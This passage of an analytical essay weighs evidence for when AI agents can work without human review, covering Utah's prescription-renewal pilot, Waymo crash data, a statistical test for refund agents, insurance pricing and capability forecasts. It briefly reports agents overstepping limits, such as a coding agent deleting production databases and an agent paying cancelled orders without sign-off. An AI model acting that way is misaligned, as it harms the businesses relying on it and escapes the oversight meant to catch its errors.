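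The weekly sample is better for catching a sudden decline than for proving that errors are rare. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, the physician would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 18%, and the physician would typically need more than a month to see one.

In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, but not for controlled substances. Accounts of the planned stages of review differ. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed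 by random checks on about 10%.

If a class of drugs had 250 renewals of its own and none contained an error, its error rate would be below about 1.2%. But 250 patients spread evenly over 191 drugs would provide little more than one case per drug.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a practitioner still had to authorise every request and could have caught the AI's mistakes, so the record couldn't show what would have happened if the AI had acted alone.

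Physicians' agreement with the AI's recommendations is closer to a raw success rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second one reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

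The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician could overturn an objection, but apparently nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had accepted, so the extra review could only raise the score. If the remaining 3% were all mistakes, 1,000 unsupervised renewals would include 30 mistakes, and checking a 10% sample would catch about three. If the first physicians were always right, there would be 90 mistakes. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

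The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a clinician, and physicians thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients waiting for a routine renewal, but the system would then approve cases it used to refer, and the results so far wouldn't show how well it handles those cases.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. One of its concerns was that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The agreement figures can't rule this out, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physicians might also have approved the renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every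 refill. After seven months the pilot was still in that first phase, so the state had not yet tested the AI without a physician's approval.

### Waymo's empty driver's seat

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has gone much further and published far more data. It operates only in parts of certain cities. In a new city it typically starts with a trained person behind the wheel, then carries its own employees with nobody in the driver's seat, and then opens to the public. It opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 but didn't offer the public freeway trips until November 2025.

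Before removing its human drivers, Waymo tried to estimate how the cars would have done without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a person ready to take over. The cars made contact with another vehicle, person or object 18 times. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the person hadn't intervened and found another 29 contacts, for a raw total of 47, more than two and a half times the number that actually happened. The simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but leaving out those 29 contacts would have given the cars credit for avoiding collisions that their drivers prevented.

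Later data come from cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo calculated that they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

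Waymo's own researchers made these comparisons, but the company has to report its crashes to US regulators, who publish the reports. The human figures are less certain, because people don't report every minor crash and the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. This uncertainty is unlikely to explain such a large gap in serious injuries. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 127 million miles would produce only about 1.4 deaths, too few for a useful comparison.

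The cars can still ask a remote worker for help when they are unsure, for example, whether a road is closed. The worker answers the question while the car keeps control of the driving. This works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the requests backed up, and stopped cars added to the congestion. A company whose agents refer hard cases to clerks could have the same problem if its supplier's website goes down and many agents refer cases at once.

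A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Every car ran the same software, so an update could correct the fault across the fleet.

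## What evidence would show the threshold being crossed, and when it might come

Utah and Waymo each planned to remove supervision in stages. A company that does the same should decide beforehand what results would justify each step. The shop with the $200 refunds could use the following test.

### A test for refunds

The test covers refunds for damaged goods that shipped in a single parcel. Everything else, including any message that mentions a lawyer, goes to a clerk.

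The agent has to get more than 97.5% of these refunds right, the break-even rate for the shop's $4 checks. The shop could ask for 119 refunds without a failure, but an agent that gets 99% right would pass that test only 30% of the time. A fairer test uses 600 refunds and allows eight failures. An agent at exactly 97.5% would average 15 failures and have less than a 4% chance of passing, while one at 99% would pass about 85% of the time. (Eight failures is also a suitable limit for 300 trials if the required rate is 95%, or 1,500 if it is 99%, because a borderline agent would again average 15.)

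The 600 refunds are new requests that arrive after the shop has finished writing the agent's instructions. The agent deals with each customer and prepares the payment, and the shop saves the agent's decision before a clerk can correct it. Another clerk, who hasn't seen that decision, works out the right outcome.

The same graders mark 600 refunds that clerks handled in the same weeks. If they fail 15% of the clerks' work, the refund policy or the grading is probably unclear, and the agent's score can't be trusted either. But the sample is too small to show whether the agent or the clerks are better. If the agent failed six times and the clerks twelve, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

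The shop also limits the total loss to $1,600, the cost of eight failures at $200 each, so that an agent with a few very expensive failures can't pass. A severe failure, such as sending one customer's data to another, ends the test immediately. Few ordinary requests create a risk of this, so the shop writes 50 dangerous ones, such as a message from someone posing as the account holder, and runs each 20 times with a simulated customer. If a request triggers a severe failure in 14% of runs, 20 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one.

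The shop should also rerun the refunds the agent got wrong. If the agent fails every time on gift orders, the shop can send those to a clerk. It then needs a new sample of 600, because almost any agent would pass if the shop could drop the failures after seeing them.

If grading a refund costs the same $9 as having a clerk process it, grading 1,200 refunds costs $10,800. If the agent gets 99% right, dropping the checks saves $2.40 per refund after subtracting the extra losses. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop recovers the grading cost in under five days. It can therefore afford to resume checking every refund and repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

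### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for banks to make such claims. Hsu is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, and several of the others work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Their working draft describes a profile for each agent a bank uses, recording how much the agent does without approval, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it.

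The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before testing. If the agent misses a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average. The bank reports each measure separately and doesn't combine them into one score. A new model can void the profile, and the profiles in the draft's two worked examples expire after a month even if nothing changes. A monthly expiry would be awkward for a shop with 20 refunds a day, because it would need the whole month to collect 600.

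The profile requires two kinds of evidence that the refund test doesn't provide. The first is that the agent stops or asks for help when a request is outside its scope, whereas the shop's 600 refunds are all inside it. The second is that people actually review what they approve. If the approval logs show that they accept nearly everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, whatever the software settings are. Banks can test reviewers by planting errors.

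The draft is much weaker on numbers. An agent that sorts financial-crime alerts must not invent facts, and it must recognise cases outside its scope "above the mandatory threshold", but the draft never gives that threshold or specifies how many times to repeat a test. Two banks could therefore issue similar profiles for an agent that fails once in 20 cases and one that fails once in 2,000. In both worked examples, a person still approves the important actions, so neither shows what evidence would be enough to drop that approval.

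Hsu and colleagues also distinguish three levels of evidence: the bank's own description of the agent, its own tests, and tests by an independent assessor. The refund test would reach only the second level, and a shop that wants to save on wages has a reason to grade its agent generously.

### Evidence from actual use

The best evidence would be a company that checks less of an agent's work without losing more as a result. It has to measure its losses by auditing a random sample, because people who check less also find fewer errors. If clerks go from reviewing every refund to reviewing 5%, the number of errors they record will fall by about 95% even if the agent hasn't improved. The losses should include what customers lose when the agent wrongly refuses them a refund.

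Waymo comes closest to providing this evidence, since it has to report crashes whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat. Anthropic has published figures showing that people check Claude Code less, but the figures don't show what those people lost as a result.

Insurance prices would be the next best evidence, because an insurer that underestimates how often agents fail loses money. If the price is known, so is roughly what the insurer expects:

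expected failure rate = premium per job × share of premiums paid out in claims / cost of one failure

Suppose an insurer covers every wrong $200 refund, charges 50 cents per refund, and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims. That means it expects the agent to get 0.15% of refunds wrong. If the policy covered only losses above $10,000, its price wouldn't show how often the agent gets ordinary refunds wrong.

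Insurers can't yet price the risk from AI agents well. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have few past claims to base prices on. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false outputs or a model that performs worse than expected. Ordinary cyber policies are mostly written for security breaches, but an agent can cause a loss while using access the company gave it.

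In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small US businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the example of an accounts-payable agent that misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off. When underwriting the policy, Cowbell considers how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them.

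Bacudo's article doesn't give a price, and the cover it describes is for direct transaction losses that result from manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. If a shop lets its agent pay refunds and the agent misjudges one, the loss may not meet any of those conditions. The policy could still be valuable, but it seems better suited to losses from agents that escape supervision than to ordinary mistakes by unsupervised agents.

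Reports differ on how common AI exclusions are. In August, Claims Journal reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording and that only some were discussing exclusions. In October, Insurance Business published *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insurers may have changed their practice in those two months, or the articles may cover different kinds of policy.

An insurance policy with both of the exclusions under discussion would leave out much of the risk that a company takes on when it stops checking an agent's work. One would exclude losses that a single model causes at many companies at once, which is the risk that a large fleet creates. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision.

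Companies may not learn what their existing insurance policies cover until they make a claim. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that disputes may already be forming. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the question with a case from April in which a coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS.

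A supplier that accepted liability for its agent's mistakes would also be risking its own money, and it should know the agent better than an insurer does. But the terms matter, because a supplier that only returns its $1 fee after its agent makes a wrong $200 refund has covered 0.5% of the loss. A startup called Harbor has raised $10 million for a more ambitious plan, which is to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor's prices could become useful evidence, although they would reflect the risk of agents under its monitoring.

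Permission from a regulator is the weakest of these four kinds of evidence, because the regulator doesn't bear the consequences of mistakes and may have other reasons to allow a service. Utah has given such permission for its acne pilot after the first 100 patients. In banking, US agencies issued guidance in April 2026 that leaves AI agents out of their rules on model risk, but this doesn't mean the agencies have found agents reliable. Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion gives banks more flexibility but leaves them without clear expectations.

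### Weak evidence

Record benchmark scores don't show that an agent has crossed the threshold. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index both fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Adoption figures don't show that the threshold has been crossed either, because people can use agents heavily and still check everything they do. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That figure doesn't show how much of the work was unsupervised, because companies pay for an agent's work whether or not someone reviews it.

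A single impressive run is misleading because people pick it from many. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Each task would take a person more than eight hours. Someone who saw only the best attempt at each task would greatly overestimate what the model could do unsupervised.

Surveys of companies' plans are even weaker evidence. A manager who plans to stop checking next year hasn't risked anything yet, and may not know how carefully the clerks check now.

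### Two forecasting questions

The two questions below have definite answers, though the exact limits in them are a matter of judgement. They replace "When will agents be reliable enough?", which is too vague to forecast.

| | Narrow question | Broad question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI agent handle one kind of refund unsupervised by 31 December 2027? | Will an AI agent fill a whole customer service role unsupervised by 31 December 2030? |
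| Amount of work | At least 100,000 refund requests at one company within 90 days | At least 26,000 tasks at one company within six months, covering everything that people in the role used to do |
| Human involvement | No review before a decision takes effect, and the agent refers at most 5% of requests to people | No review before an action takes effect, and the agent refers at most 1% of tasks to people |
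| Accuracy | At most eight failures in a random sample of 1,500, with blind grading | The same, plus at most eight failures in 300 tasks from rare kinds of work |
| Severity | No failure costs over $10,000 | No failure costs over $100,000 |
| Losses | Average loss per refund, including customers' losses, is no higher than in the last 90 days with full checking | Average loss per task, including customers' losses, is no higher than in the last six months with people in the role |
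| Proof | An outside auditor publishes a signed report by the deadline | The same |

A kind of work is rare if it makes up less than 1% of the tasks. If the company changes the model during the period, it has to repeat the accuracy samples.

The broad question needs the extra sample because success on routine tasks can hide failures on the hard ones. The role described earlier has 950 routine tasks and 50 hard ones each week. If an agent got 99.9% of the routine tasks right and referred ten of the hard ones, it could fail more than a fifth of the other 40 and still have a 99% success rate overall.

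Both questions resolve as "no" if nobody publishes an audit. A company might meet every other condition without publishing the results, so the answers will probably lag behind what agents can do.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and few directly address when companies will stop checking its work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes close with a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI.

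*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They combined this with several extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027. One extrapolation, based on how much faster staff said they worked with AI, pointed to mid-2028.

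There are reasons to be cautious about this. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4%. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence behind its estimate had several plausible interpretations. And the forecast concerns ability, but a company whose AI outperforms its staff could still want people to approve its payments.

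Small changes in assumptions have previously moved the group's dates by more than a year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for a milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had decided that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

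Cotra was more cautious. In early 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and the general public did worst. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

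Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that if they predicted something within six months, it usually took between six and 18.

This looks very different from the record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled forecasts had come true by August. The misses include a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts any that miss their deadline as wrong. A prediction that comes true a year late is still useful evidence about the direction of progress.

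*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. At 75%, progress that the scenario predicted would take a year takes 16 months.

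Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Their forecasting record is therefore a good reason to expect capabilities sooner than cautious forecasters do, but a much weaker reason to expect companies to hand over whole jobs sooner.

### How the date moves

The date depends heavily on the required success rate and on how fast time horizons are assumed to grow. The table starts from April 2026, when the 80% horizon was three hours, and estimates when agents could do eight-hour software tasks at higher success rates, assuming a constant chance of failure per minute. The two growth rates come from *metr time horizons now 10x year*, which estimates that horizons grew about threefold per year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold per year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

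| Required success rate | Horizons grow tenfold a year | Horizons grow threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| 97.5% | August 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 99% | January 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |
| 99.9% | January 2029 | Early 2032 |

Using the slope of GPT-5's logistic curve would make the dates for 99% about four months later in the fast column and nine months later in the slow one. In October, Todd thought the 80% horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. That would fit the slow column better, since the fast one has the horizon passing eight hours in September.

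The difference between benchmarks and real work matters even more. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI stayed the same, it would add another 18 months to the fast dates and more than three years to the slow ones. An agent would then reach 99% on eight-hour jobs at a company like OpenAI between mid-2029 and early 2033.

Even these dates assume that a long enough time horizon is sufficient. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, and now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers. A whole customer service role is even harder to express as a number of hours.

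For short tasks, the same calculation gives a date that has already passed. A three-hour horizon at 80% reliability implies a horizon of about 20 minutes at 97.5%, so an agent could have handled refunds that take a newcomer ten minutes at that reliability in April. This is probably too optimistic, because assuming a constant failure rate overestimated METR's measured 80% horizons, and refunds aren't software tasks. Still, the shop has good reason to run its 600-refund test now.
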